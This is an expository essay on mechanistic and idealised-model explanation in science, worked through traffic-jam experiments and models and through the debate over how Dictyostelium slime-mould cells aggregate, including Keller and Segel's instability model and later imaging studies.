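# Mechanistic and idealised-model explanation in science

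## What scientific explanations and models are

Scientists explain how a system behaves in two main ways. A mechanistic explanation identifies the system's real parts, what they do and how they fit together. An idealised-model explanation uses a simplified mathematical system that behaves like the real one, and gives reasons why the differences between the two don't matter. For example, a traffic jam can form without an accident or roadworks. A mechanistic explanation describes how one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes harder, and so on until cars half a kilometre back stop. An idealised-model explanation leaves out individual drivers and gives a density, in cars per kilometre, above which smooth flow is unstable and a small disturbance can grow into a jam.

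Philosophers of science and working scientists disagree about how mechanistic and idealised-model explanations relate, and about whether a simplified model explains anything. Researchers who study artificial neural networks are now divided along similar lines. Some take the networks apart, as biologists do with organisms, and others build simplified models of them, as physicists do with physical systems.

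The density explanation of traffic jams has good experimental support. Some traffic engineers believed that every jam is caused by a bottleneck, and that "phantom" jams are those whose bottleneck nobody has looked hard enough to find. A flat, uniform circular track has no bottleneck, so it makes a good test. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) report building a track 314 metres around in the Nagoya Dome, a Japanese baseball stadium. Students drove identical cars around it, aiming for 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars, sometimes jammed with 28 or 30, and jammed with 32 or 34. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped cars moved backwards around the track at about 20 km/h, roughly as fast as jams move on real expressways.

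### Describing, predicting and explaining

In the Nagoya results, a plot of the flow of cars past a point against the density of cars climbs along a single curve at low densities and scatters widely at high ones. The plot describes traffic, and anyone who has it and can count cars can also predict jams, but neither the description nor the prediction explains why jams form. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, makes the same point with Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from one material into another. The law is accurate and general, but it doesn't explain why light bends at all. For prediction, the usual example is the barometer. Ross, in *Explanation in Biology*, points out that its reading reliably predicts a storm without explaining it, because air pressure causes both.

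The covering-law account, long the leading theory of explanation, holds that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the conditions that held beforehand, which makes explanation look much like prediction. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set it out in 1948, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* dates the recent discussion of the subject from its development. For example, when a mercury thermometer is put in boiling water, the mercury dips before it rises. The glass heats first and expands, which makes more room inside, so the level drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, so the level rises. Both the dip and the rise can be deduced from the laws of thermal expansion and a description of the thermometer.

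The covering-law account works well for thermometers but runs into trouble with flagpoles. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length L = h / tan θ. One can deduce the shadow's length from the height, the angle and the laws of optics, and this seems a good explanation of the shadow. But one can also deduce the height from the shadow, since h = L tan θ. Under the covering-law account that is an explanation too, though nobody thinks a pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. The account also allows irrelevant facts into explanations. Men who take birth-control pills don't get pregnant, and as Craver notes, nothing in the logic of the account excludes the pills from the explanation. Biologists also explain many things without having any strict laws to deduce them from.

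The obvious fix is to bring in causes. The pole causes the shadow by blocking the light, but the shadow has no effect on the pole. Wesley Salmon built a theory on this idea in a 1984 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Salmon distinguished tracing the causal history of an event from showing the causes at work inside it, and drew nearly all his examples from physics, such as billiard-ball collisions.

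In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward judged Salmon's book the most interesting general treatment of the subject since Hempel's. He went on to develop one of the most widely used accounts of causation, which is based on the idea of intervention. In the version given in Ross's *Causal Explanation in Biology*, X causes Y if there are background circumstances in which an intervention that changed X, and no other variable, would change Y or the probability of Y. A good explanation then shows how the outcome would have differed if a given factor had been different. For example, sawing two metres off the pole shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering the light does not change the pole. Similarly, jamming the barometer's needle at "fair" does not prevent the storm.

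Density passes this test, because the jams disappear when only 25 cars are on the Nagoya ring. The way people drive passes it too. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes ring-road experiments with 22 cars in which a wave of braking and accelerating built up within about 90 seconds. Then one car switched to automatic speed control, with a human still steering, and the wave soon died away, although the number of cars had not changed. Similarly, on the first day of the Nagoya experiment, the students drove extremely cautiously, and their speeds fluctuated no more at high density than at low, even with 40 cars on the ring. The team kept only the warm-up sessions from that day. So the density threshold is real, but it holds for people who drive in the ordinary way, which is one of the "background circumstances" in Woodward's definition.

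### Models, abstraction and idealisation

Nobody can answer every what-if question by clearing out a baseball stadium, so scientists use models. A model represents some part of the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls its target system. For traffic, the usual choice is a car-following model, a set of equations with one for each car. In a well-known example, the optimal velocity model, each driver has a preferred speed V that depends on the gap to the car in front, and corrects towards it:

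acceleration = a × (V(gap) − current speed)

The number a measures how quickly drivers correct their speed. Cars on a ring with equal gaps and equal speeds carry on like that for ever if nothing disturbs them. A small disturbance to one car grows if V′, the change in preferred speed for each extra metre of gap, is greater than a/2, and otherwise dies out. The flow is therefore unstable when drivers' preferred speed depends strongly on the gap and they respond to it too slowly. On a nearly empty road, drivers go at their top speed whatever the gap, so V′ is close to zero and the flow is stable. When the cars are closer together, V′ can rise past a/2. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) recounts how Bando and colleagues showed in this way that free flow turns into congestion as average density increases. *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models*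 (2024) notes that delays in drivers' responses break the stability of most car-following models.

The equation omits the colour of the cars and the drivers' taste in music. This is abstraction, which means leaving out detail without saying anything false. The encyclopedia's example is a model of the planets that gives only their positions over time. Some philosophers use the word more loosely and also apply it to leaving out a factor that matters. The equation also gives every driver the same preferences and reflexes, which is untrue. This is idealisation, which means deliberately misdescribing a system, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless.

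Idealisation needs more defence than abstraction because its false assumptions might be what produces the result. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, warns that a model can reproduce a real system's pattern even though the real system produces it in a very different way. Traffic researchers face this problem. In the classical account, even the smallest disturbance can turn smooth flow into stop-and-go waves once traffic exceeds a certain density. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) presents a model in which smooth flow survives small disturbances and gives way to waves only when the disturbances pass a critical size. Both models produce the waves, so observing the waves is not enough to tell which model is right about real roads. According to the same paper, nobody completely understands how the waves arise and persist, even after more than seventy years of research.

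### Three questions about traffic jams

Whether a braking driver or a critical density better explains a traffic jam depends on what about the jam needs explaining. Philosophers call this the explanandum, and it is easy to state too vaguely. Ross asks scientists to specify both a property and a contrast. "Why does this patient have a pulsing ringing in the right ear?" might mean why the right ear rather than the left, why pulsing rather than tonal, or why ringing rather than silence. Each question can have a different answer.

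"Why do traffic jams happen?" is at least as ambiguous. Someone stuck in traffic may want to know why this particular jam happened. The answer is a history of who braked, how hard, and how close the next car was. Critical density does little to explain this, since the road may have been above it for half an hour without a jam. On the Nagoya ring, traffic with 28 or 30 cars both flowed and jammed at the same density.

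A traffic engineer is more likely to ask how a stream of cars can produce jams. To answer that, the engineer needs to know what drivers respond to, how late they respond, and how single-file traffic carries each response back to the next car. Who braked today hardly matters. The engineer is looking for a mechanism, meaning parts whose activities and organisation together produce the phenomenon. The same information helps someone design an automated car to damp the waves.

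Another question is why quite different systems jam in the same way. *Universal flow-density relation of single-file bicycle, pedestrian and car motion* (Zhang, Mehner and colleagues, 2013) compares experiments on cyclists in single file with earlier results for cars and pedestrians. All three flow freely, jam, and form stop-and-go waves. Once the researchers rescaled space and time to allow for each kind of traveller's size and unhindered speed, one curve of flow against density described all of them. Physics World's *Transition from flocking to jamming recreated in the lab* describes an experiment in which millions of tiny self-propelled beads raced around a track and, at a threshold density, formed a solid plug that kept moving backwards.

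Beads have no brakes or reaction times, so adding more detail about drivers takes us further from an answer here. We need a reason why the differences between a cyclist and a Toyota don't affect the curve. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice call this kind of explanation a minimal model explanation. The curve describes the pattern well but doesn't supply that reason. The beads are weaker evidence of a shared pattern, since a threshold and a plug that moves backwards resemble a motorway only fairly loosely.

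### Facts in the world or representations of them

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is. On the ontic view, it is a fact or structure in the world, so the braking and closing gaps are the explanation of the jam, even if nobody finds out about them. On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation, such as a description, a diagram or a set of equations, that gives people knowledge of why the jam formed.

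Craver, a prominent defender of the ontic view, distinguishes four uses of the word "explain". A teacher explains the nerve impulse to a class, flows of sodium and potassium ions explain it, a set of equations explains it, and, in a slightly strained sense, a student's mental picture explains it. Craver thinks the second use is the most basic. He argues that some things surely have explanations that nobody will ever discover, which makes little sense if an explanation has to be on a page or in a head. He also points out that a teacher could give a clear lecture on how black holes inside the cell produce nerve impulses, and the class could leave satisfied. The lecture would still fail as an explanation, because flows of ions actually produce the impulses. Craver concludes that psychologists and anthropologists can study which explanations people in different cultures accept, but that this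 doesn't show which explanations people ought to accept.

The main objection is that facts are the wrong sort of thing to be good or bad. Craver agrees that ontic explanations are neither (they "just are"), but also wants a theory that separates good explanations from bad ones. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, argues that these two commitments conflict, since only a representation can succeed or fail. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, add that causes in the world are particular, like one driver's foot on one pedal. Scientists mostly want to explain classes of events, such as traffic jams in general, which are not particular things in the world.

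A defender of the ontic view can make the weaker claim that explanations are representations, but explain only if they describe the relevant facts correctly. Wright and van Eck reply that this gives up the ontic view altogether. Others doubt that the dispute is worth having in this form. Oleksowicz, in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, holds that science needs both ontic and epistemic standards, and Hochstein (2025), in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, attributes disputes about mechanistic explanation partly to people confusing distinct questions. That seems fair as far as the word "explanation" goes, but there is also a real disagreement about what to make of false models.

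Craver accepts that idealised models are useful. Pretending that a nerve fibre is a perfect cylinder can reveal something true about it. For Craver, though, the model only conveys information about the explanation, which is in the nerve itself. Bokulich thinks a fiction can itself explain, and gives the tides as an example. Oceanographers explain tides with Newton's gravitational force, but according to general relativity there is no such force, only curved spacetime. Bokulich found no article on tides in the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* that mentions general relativity. It would be odd to deny that oceanographers can explain the tides, since Newton's theory lets them correctly answer what-if questions. For example, if the moon were twice as far away, its tide-raising force would be an eighth as strong, because that force falls with the cube of distance. Bokulich makes an exception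 for scientists who are trying to find out what exists, because they need a picture that is at least roughly true.

The tides are a favourable case for Bokulich, because Newton's theory is an excellent approximation to Einstein's for the earth and moon, and a defender of the ontic view can say that this is why it works. Deciding between the two views would take a model with much looser ties to its target. Still, the example isolates their disagreement over whether a model has to describe the structures that produce a phenomenon or only get right how the phenomenon depends on other things.

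Pairing the ontic view with mechanisms and the epistemic view with idealised models is unreliable. Craver's list of structures that might explain something includes laws and symmetries as well as causes. William Bechtel, who helped to found the modern study of mechanistic explanation, regards explaining as something scientists do with representations.

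## Two explanations of how slime-mould cells gather

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a harder case than the tides, because its best-known mathematical model is only loosely tied to the real organism. *Dictyostelium* lives in soil as separate amoebae, each about a hundredth of a millimetre long, which eat bacteria and multiply by dividing. When the bacteria run out, the amoebae spread out evenly. Some hours later they start crawling towards scattered centres, a process biologists call aggregation. At each centre they pile up into a slug, which crawls away and turns into a stalk carrying spores.

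The amoebae find the centres by chemotaxis, moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical that biologists called acrasin long before they knew what it was. According to Princeton University's *Scientists discover the molecular heart of collective behavior* (2010), the biologist John Bonner and collaborators showed in 1967 that cyclic AMP attracts the cells. Cyclic AMP, or cAMP, is a small molecule that carries signals inside the cells of many organisms. The amoebae also release an enzyme, acrasinase, that breaks acrasin down.

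Chemotaxis explains how an amoeba reaches an existing centre. But if evenly spread cells all release acrasin at the same rate, its concentration is the same everywhere and there is no gradient to follow. We therefore still need to explain how centres form in an even layer of cells.

### Founder cells

One explanation is that a few of the cells are special. Sussman and Ennis, who worked on slime moulds in the 1950s, called these cells initiators and their neighbours responders. Other biologists have called them founder cells or pacemaker cells. The evidence was that the number of centres rose in proportion to the number of cells and, in small samples, followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare, independent events. Sussman and Ennis also reported a distinctive-looking type of cell and argued that these cells were the founders.

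To see why the counts seemed to point to founders, suppose that one cell in 2,000 is a founder and that each sample has 1,000 cells (both numbers are invented). Samples then contain half a founder on average. About 61% contain none, 30% one and 9% two or more, so the number of centres should vary in the same proportions. But the proportions would be identical if all the cells were alike and each had a one in 2,000 chance of starting a centre. The counts suggest that something rare starts a centre, but they don't distinguish a rare kind of cell from a rare event in an ordinary one.

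The centre's role was also puzzling. If cells crawl towards acrasin, one would expect the centre to produce the most acrasin, but experimenters often failed to find that it did. Keller and Segel (1970), in *Initiation of Slime Mold Aggregation Viewed as an Instability*, describe a solution by the biologist B. M. Shaffer, who proposed that the centre sends out a series of impulses that orient the cells. Such a centre need not make more acrasin than its surroundings, as long as it pulses first and keeps the rhythm.

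Founder cells and impulses paced by a centre together make a mechanistic explanation, with parts (founders and responders), activities (pulsing and crawling) and an organisation in which the founder leads. But a centre could pace the impulses without containing any special cell, so evidence for the impulses is not automatically evidence for founders.

### Keller and Segel's uniform population

Evelyn Fox Keller, who had trained as a physicist, and Lee Segel, an applied mathematician, assumed that all the amoebae are alike. In their model, an even layer of cells is stable early in the cells' lives, and any clump that forms by chance disperses. Later every cell changes in the same way, until the even layer becomes unstable and a chance clump can grow into a centre. Keller and Segel worked out what would follow from this change without trying to explain why it happens.

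Their full model has four equations, for the amoebae, the acrasin, the acrasinase, and the short-lived complex that forms when acrasinase binds to acrasin. They then assumed that the complex forms as fast as it breaks up and that the total amount of enzyme is constant, which left only two equations. Neither equation refers to individual cells. The amoebae become a smooth density n, much as one might describe a crowd by the number of people per square metre, and the acrasin becomes a concentration c. Along a single line, with x for position and t for time, and with some of the letters changed, the equations are:

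∂c/∂t = n f(c) − k c + D ∂²c/∂x²

∂n/∂t = M ∂²n/∂x² − ∂/∂x (S ∂c/∂x)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which acrasin and amoebae build up at a given spot. In the acrasin equation, each amoeba makes acrasin at a rate f, which may depend on how much acrasin already surrounds it. Acrasin breaks down at a rate set by k and diffuses at a rate set by D. The term ∂²c/∂x² is negative at a peak and positive in a trough, so diffusion lowers peaks and fills troughs. In the amoeba equation, M measures how vigorously the cells wander at random, which spreads them out just as diffusion does, and S measures how strongly a slope in acrasin draws them uphill. (Keller and Segel let k vary with c. Treating it as constant makes the algebra easier and leaves the form of the result unchanged.)

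### When does a small clump grow?

Keller and Segel answered this with linear stability analysis, the same method that gives the a/2 threshold in the car-following model. This involves finding a state in which nothing changes and working out whether a very small disturbance to it grows or shrinks. For example, a ball can rest at the bottom of a bowl or balance on top of an upturned one, but it comes back after a nudge only if it is at the bottom.

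For the amoebae, the unchanging state is an even layer with density n₀ and acrasin concentration c₀. There are no slopes, so nothing flows, and production only has to balance breakdown:

n₀ f = k c₀

Now add a faint ripple to both the amoebae and the acrasin:

n = n₀ + A cos(qx) e^(σt)

c = c₀ + B cos(qx) e^(σt)

A and B are the heights of the ripples, both tiny, and 2π/q is the distance from one crest to the next. The ripples grow exponentially if the growth rate σ is positive and die away if it is negative.

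The word "linear" refers to an approximation that drops every term in which two small quantities are multiplied together, because a thousandth of a thousandth is only a millionth. Any small disturbance is a sum of ripples of different lengths. Under this approximation the ripples don't affect one another, so it is enough to test them one at a time.

Putting the ripples into the two equations gives:

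σB = f A + (n₀f′ − k − Dq²) B

σA = S q² B − M q² A

Here f′ is the extra acrasin that each cell makes for each unit of extra acrasin around it. The borderline between growing and dying is σ = 0. At that point the amoeba equation reduces to A = (S/M) B. Substituting this into the acrasin equation and dividing by B gives the borderline, and the ripple grows if:

S f/M + n₀f′ > k + Dq²

The terms on the left represent the processes that build up a clump. Extra amoebae make extra acrasin, which attracts more amoebae and may stimulate them to make even more acrasin. The terms on the right represent the breakdown and diffusion of acrasin, which flatten the clump. Random wandering also flattens it, which is why S is divided by M.

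Diffusion takes longer to level out crests that are far apart, so Dq² is smallest for the longest ripples, and they become unstable first. For very long ripples it is close to zero and drops out. Keller and Segel also thought it plausible that amoebae respond to relative differences in acrasin, so that a rise from 10 units to 11 attracts them as much as a rise from 100 to 110. In that case S = δn/c, where the constant δ is the cells' chemotactic sensitivity. Since n₀f = kc₀, most of the symbols then cancel, and the even layer is unstable if:

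δ/M + n₀f′/k > 1

The ratio δ/M compares the cells' sensitivity to acrasin with their random movement, and n₀f′/k compares acrasin's feedback on its own production with its breakdown.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ/M is 0.6 and the feedback is 0.3. The sum is 0.9, and chance clumps disperse. If every cell's sensitivity then doubles, δ/M rises to 1.2, the sum becomes 1.5, and chance clumps grow. All the cells have changed by the same amount, so none of them is special, and where the centres appear depends on where the chance clumps were.

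### Evidence for an instability

The theory requires cells to change in this way around the time they gather. Keller and Segel sent an early version to Bonner, who told them that the Princeton group had just measured such a change. The cells' sensitivity to acrasin and the rate at which they produced it had each risen a hundredfold over a period that spanned the start of aggregation. The non-aggregating mutants that biologists had examined showed no such rise.

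Keller and Segel took this as strong support. It does support the idea that the whole population changes, but the founder-cell account would also predict a rise in sensitivity, since it needs cells that can respond to the founders. The rise in acrasin production may matter less than it seems. In the simplest form of the condition, making more acrasin everywhere has no effect unless it also strengthens the feedback, because it raises the background against which cells detect differences.

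They also proposed a test using drops of water. A small drop has no room for long ripples, so diffusion flattens clumps in it more effectively. Amoebae at a given density should therefore start to gather later in a small drop than in a large one. The biologist T. M. Konijn pointed out that he had already reported such delays in 1968. If founders started aggregation, one might instead expect prompt gathering in small drops that happened to contain a founder and none in the rest. But the Poisson counts suggest that small samples do differ in roughly this way, so the drop test doesn't settle which explanation is right.

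Keller and Segel took their way of looking at aggregation from physics. When one heats a thin layer of fluid from below, the fluid at the bottom becomes lighter than the fluid above it. With gentle heating, any small movement dies away. Past a threshold, small movements grow, and the layer breaks up into roughly hexagonal convection cells, although no part of the fluid was special beforehand. (Alan Turing had suggested in 1952 that instabilities might also start biological patterns.)

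They also used convection to predict the pattern the amoebae would form. Their linear analysis gives no reason to expect separate clumps rather than long parallel streaks, and they expected clumps mainly because convection tends to produce hexagons. They did not expect the clumps to be as regular as convection cells, because the pattern in a fluid becomes more even as the fluid keeps circulating, whereas amoebae gather only once.

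### Infinite territories

The simplified model also leads to a false prediction. The longest ripples become unstable first, so the distance between centres should be infinite when aggregation begins, but real centres draw in cells from territories of limited size. Keller and Segel conceded that this was physically unrealistic but saw "no cause for alarm". In other stability problems they had seen, an infinite wavelength in a crude model meant only that the real one was too large for the model to measure. Preliminary calculations with all four equations gave a finite spacing, and Keller and Segel argued that the spacing would also be finite if amoebae could not detect slopes below a certain limit. They were even somewhat pleased with the prediction, because Bonner had told them that aggregation sometimes seems to begin with a barely visible swirl across the whole dish.

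This is a fair defence, though it relied on calculations that Keller and Segel had yet to publish. The simplified equations do better than they thought. Their statement that infinitely long ripples also grow fastest is wrong when the feedback term on its own is below 1. Amoebae would have to crawl infinitely far to form an infinitely long ripple, so its growth rate is zero. With the same invented values of 1.2 and 0.3, and with M, D and k set to 1, the fastest-growing ripple is about 14 units long, where a unit is roughly the distance that acrasin diffuses before it breaks down. The predicted spacing is therefore infinite only at the threshold and finite beyond it.

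### "Unnecessary" founders and a "specific mechanism"

Keller and Segel listed five properties that they considered unnecessary to explain the onset of aggregation and the spacing of centres: markedly special centres, sticky cells, abrupt changes in the cells' physiology, impulses paced by the centre, and a substance that keeps centres apart. Amoebae can gather without founder cells in the model, but Keller and Segel wrote that it remained to be seen whether real amoebae use them anyway. They joked that the amoebae might not realise the spacing substance was unnecessary.

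Philosophers call an explanation "how-possibly" if it shows how something could arise, without evidence that it does arise that way. The hundredfold rise in sensitivity is some evidence that cells gather the way Keller and Segel describe, but it doesn't rule out founder cells.

Keller and Segel describe their account as "a specific mechanism for a particular morphogenetic process", meaning a process by which an organism takes shape. The word "mechanism" is partly justified, because their equations include amoebae, acrasin and an enzyme, and describe what each of them does. But the equations also idealise, by treating separate cells as a smooth density and assuming that all cells are identical. And the explanation doesn't depend much on what the parts are. Keller and Segel needed the chemical identity of acrasin only to estimate some of the parameters, and they held that the merit of seeing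 aggregation as an instability was independent of their particular simplifications. Their account is therefore an idealised-model explanation in the sense used here, even though it also describes a mechanism.

One of the simplifications turned out to be more serious than the others because it left the model without pulses. Biologists had often seen waves of fast inward movement during aggregation, as one would expect if the centre sent out impulses. In the simplified equations σ is always a real number, so a small disturbance can grow or shrink but can't oscillate. Keller and Segel knew this and suggested that the full model might become unstable in an oscillating way, as a rotating layer of fluid does when heated from below, but they left the question for further work.

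### Watching the first pulses

Many biologists continued to favour founder cells, which Keller later attributed to a habit of looking for something in charge. A model can also be used to study whether a single cell could act as a founder. A lone amoeba that releases cAMP can stimulate itself to release more, but the cAMP also diffuses away and breaks down. *Pacemakers in aggregation fields of Dictyostelium discoideum* (1988) uses a model of how cells relay signals and adapt to them to find the conditions under which one cell on an infinite surface could keep pulsing. Whether it can depends on how strong the self-stimulation is compared with the losses.

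By 2010 researchers could watch cAMP levels change inside living cells. Gregor, Fujimoto and colleagues (2010), in *The Onset of Collective Behavior in Social Amoebae*, found that pulses kept coming from the same place while cells constantly moved in and out of it. This is hard to explain if the source of the pulses is a single founder cell. They also kept cells in a chamber of flowing liquid to control the level of cAMP around them. Isolated cells, like whole populations, switched from not pulsing to pulsing rhythmically depending on that level, so a cell can act as a pacemaker because of its surroundings.

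Prindle and Hasty (2010), in *Stochastic Emergence of Groupthink*, a commentary on this work, describe how a rhythm could spread through a population. When there is too little cAMP for regular pulsing, single cells still pulse occasionally at random. Each pulse makes nearby cells more likely to pulse, and patches of cells begin to pulse together. Patches that make more cAMP pulse faster and take over the slower ones, until one rhythm dominates. Gregor and colleagues also built a mathematical model of these cells, which matched the measured relationship between cell density and pulse frequency only when they included the random pulses. Cells kept oscillating even when the surrounding cAMP was constant and far above the level that saturates their receptors, so the rhythm comes from inside the cell.

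The first pulses are so rare that a microscope with a narrow view could easily miss them. For *Exploring rare cellular activity in more than one million cells*, Ichimura, Kakizuka and colleagues (2021) built a microscope with a 120-megapixel sensor and filmed about 240,000 amoebae at once, taking an image every 30 seconds. Until five and a half hours after the cells began to starve, most images showed fewer than ten of them pulsing, or less than 0.004%. Then small waves began to appear. The team traced one wave back to a single cell, whose neighbours pulsed shortly afterwards.

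The cells all came from a single clone, and the one that fires first need not be a special "founder" cell, just as the first driver to brake need not be an unusual driver. Ichimura and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on how the large-scale pattern forms.

The best evidence against individual founders comes from tracking many cells through repeated pulses. In *Controlling periodic long-range signalling to drive a morphogenetic transition*, Ford, Manhart and colleagues (2023) found that before the first waves each cell fired about once every 12 minutes on average. A cell needed a few minutes to recover after a pulse, but otherwise its chance of firing did not seem to depend on when it had last fired. The pulses came from varying places, and most did not start a wave. Ford and colleagues judged this inconsistent with individual pacemaker cells organising the waves.

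They also checked for differences between cells once regular waves were under way. A cell that fired ahead of its neighbours had a 60% chance of firing early again in the next wave and a 35% chance of firing late. This tendency is weak, and looks more like a short memory than a sign of a separate type of cell. They measured it after the waves had begun, so it is only indirect evidence about the cells that fire first.

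Ford and colleagues did not rule out that a dense cluster of cells might act together as a pacemaker. In *Spontaneous center formation in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Vidal-Henriquez and Gholami (2019) used a simulation to show how this could happen without any special cells. They gave every cell the same parameters and scattered the cells at random. The cAMP from small isolated clusters diffused away, so they did not pulse, but clusters above a critical size did, and larger ones pulsed faster.

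In a larger field of cells, at half the density of a full single layer, the result depended on how fast cAMP broke down outside the cells. At 4.0 per minute, most of the field pulsed together, and at 7.0 it stayed quiet. At 5.5, denser areas became centres and the sparser areas around them relayed their waves. The cells in the denser areas differed from the rest only in having closer neighbours. This is a how-possibly explanation of where centres form, because Vidal-Henriquez and Gholami did not test whether real centres start in the densest places.

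### Do the moving cells follow a leader?

Even if no special cell starts the pulses, the amoebae might follow a leader once they begin to move. De Palo, Yi and Endres (2017), in *A critical-like collective state leads to long-range cell communication in Dictyostelium discoideum*, looked for signs of a leader in the small variations in the cells' directions. These variations should be independent if each cell responds separately to a leader, but correlated if the cells respond to one another. Similarly, when people walking towards a church tower can all see it, one person's swerve doesn't affect the others, but if they can't see it and follow whoever is near them, the swerve spreads.

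De Palo and colleagues simulated groups of 600 to 1,200 identical cells. They analysed the simulations and existing films of real aggregation in the same way; in the films, about a tenth of the cells carried a fluorescent marker. In the simulations, cells' directions varied together over distances much larger than the gap between neighbours. In both the simulations and the films, the distance over which they did so increased when the cells began streaming towards centres, and it was also greater when the team examined a larger area. The team concluded that the cells organise themselves, and compared the streaming stage to a phase transition in physics, near which a small disturbance can affect a whole system.

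This is good evidence that the cells influence one another, but weaker evidence about whether there is a leader. If a founder's signals reached distant cells only by relay, those cells would still be responding to their neighbours, so their directions could vary together. De Palo and colleagues note that leadership and self-organisation can coexist. Their films also covered only a threefold range of cell densities, which is narrow for testing a comparison with phase transitions.

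### Centres made of moving waves

Ford and colleagues found that a mature centre is a rotating wave of cAMP. About five to six hours after starvation begins, broken waves curl into spirals. The inner end, or tip, of the spiral keeps circling, and each circuit sends another wave outwards. The cells at the tip are replaced as it moves on, so the rhythm is a property of the wave pattern rather than of any particular cells. Over time, the time the tip took to complete a circuit fell from 5.5 minutes to 3.5, and the radius of its path shrank from about 100 micrometres to 20. Once the waves came less than 4.5 minutes apart, the cells began to migrate together.

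To test whether the rhythm causes the migration, the team used cells engineered to make cAMP when exposed to light, and lit a small patch at fixed intervals. Cells gathered at the patch only when the pulses came between 3.5 and 4.5 minutes apart. At shorter intervals, the surrounding cells could not keep up and missed every second pulse. When the team instead shortened the interval gradually from 5 minutes to 3.5 over an hour, the patch drew in unusually many cells, including some from neighbouring territories. The team knew of no founder cell in the patch, and only the light set it apart. This strongly supports Shaffer's idea that the centre paces the signals, and shows that an otherwise ordinary patch can pace them.

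In Keller and Segel's simplified model, amoebae and acrasin build up together. These experiments fit this poorly, because the spirals started speeding up as soon as they formed, while the density of cells around the centre rose sharply only about an hour later. A popular explanation for the speed-up had been that crowding makes the cells collectively quicker to respond, but the timing counts against crowding as the initial cause.

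Ford and colleagues also considered whether the spiral sped up because its path was shrinking. They placed agarose particles with radii of 25 to 150 micrometres among the cells. Some spirals caught on the particles, which stopped their paths from shrinking fully, but these spirals still sped up. The team prefer the explanation that frequent waves make each cell readier to fire, which makes the waves more frequent still. This resembles the feedback term in Keller and Segel's condition, except that the feedback increases the readiness to pulse rather than a steady output of acrasin.

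The number of cells does affect the rhythm at a later stage. In *From microscope to model*, Saitia, Lai and colleagues (2026) filmed rotating clusters of roughly 50 to 1,000 cells under a layer of agar. In clusters with a single spiral, the wave took about 3.5 minutes to go round in the smallest and nearly 8 in the largest. Their simulation reproduced this slowing only when they let the conditions that control cAMP levels vary with cluster size, and they suggest that the rate of cAMP breakdown is responsible. If they are right, a model that treats this rate as fixed can go wrong as cells crowd together. Because the clusters had already gathered, the results are little evidence of what starts aggregation.

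### What each explanation got right

As with traffic jams, which explanation is better depends on the question. Keller and Segel's approach better explains why amoebae gather now when they didn't an hour ago, because it attributes the gathering to a change in the whole population. A founder cell that had been there all along would not explain the timing. The switch to rhythmic pulsing that Gregor and colleagues observed is evidence for a real threshold, though it is a threshold for pulsing, not the one Keller and Segel calculated.

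The founder-cell account seems to better explain why the cells gather in one spot and not another, because it identifies a difference between the two spots. But researchers have found plausible differences that need no special type of cell, such as a random early pulse or a slightly denser patch. Keller and Segel were probably right to attribute the location to chance, although their equations leave out the pulses through which chance seems to act.

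How the cells are guided to a centre is a separate question, and Shaffer came closer to answering it. Keller and Segel were right that clumps can form in their model without impulses paced by a centre. In *Dictyostelium*, though, the timing of the impulses largely determines whether cells gather, and anyone who used the 1970 list to decide what to look for under a microscope would have missed that timing.

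The idea that a population of similar cells can become unstable has lasted better than the equations Keller and Segel used to support it. The cells in Vidal-Henriquez and Gholami's model pulse and relay signals, unlike those in the 1970 model, and they still form centres without founders. That is some reason to think the idea doesn't depend on the details Keller and Segel got wrong. But an idea that survives any change of equations is difficult to refute, because its defenders can blame each failed prediction on the model's simplifications, as Keller and Segel did with the prediction of infinite territories.

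## Mechanistic explanation and the demand that models map onto parts

Requiring the parts of a model to match parts of the real system is one way to stop modellers from blaming every failure on a simplification. Some philosophers of science require this of any model that is supposed to explain how a system works, and they think of such systems as mechanisms.

The best-known definition of a mechanism comes from Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000). They define it as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the slime mould, the entities include amoebae and cAMP molecules, and the activities include pulsing, diffusing and crawling. The mechanism starts with an even layer of hungry cells and finishes with a slug. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism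 as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. Their definition includes no start or finish, so it more easily fits mechanisms that run in cycles, such as a heart or the rotating waves in a mature slime-mould centre.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives an earlier definition by Stuart Glennan, in which the parts interact "according to direct causal laws". It also notes that the number of definitions grew over the following decade. All the definitions given here involve parts that act on one another.

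The parts of a mechanism also have to be organised, so a list of parts is not a mechanistic explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with William Wimsatt's contrast between mechanisms and aggregates. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains doesn't change it, whereas swapping two wheels in a clock will probably stop the clock.

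### Looking back and looking inside

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) accuse their critics of confusing two kinds of explanation that mechanists accept. What they call an "etiological" explanation identifies earlier causes, while a constitutive explanation identifies the parts at work inside the system now. For example, kidneys keep the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood steady. A biologist can explain this etiologically, by describing how natural selection shaped kidneys or how a kidney grows in the embryo, or constitutively, by describing what the kidney's filters and tubules are doing now.

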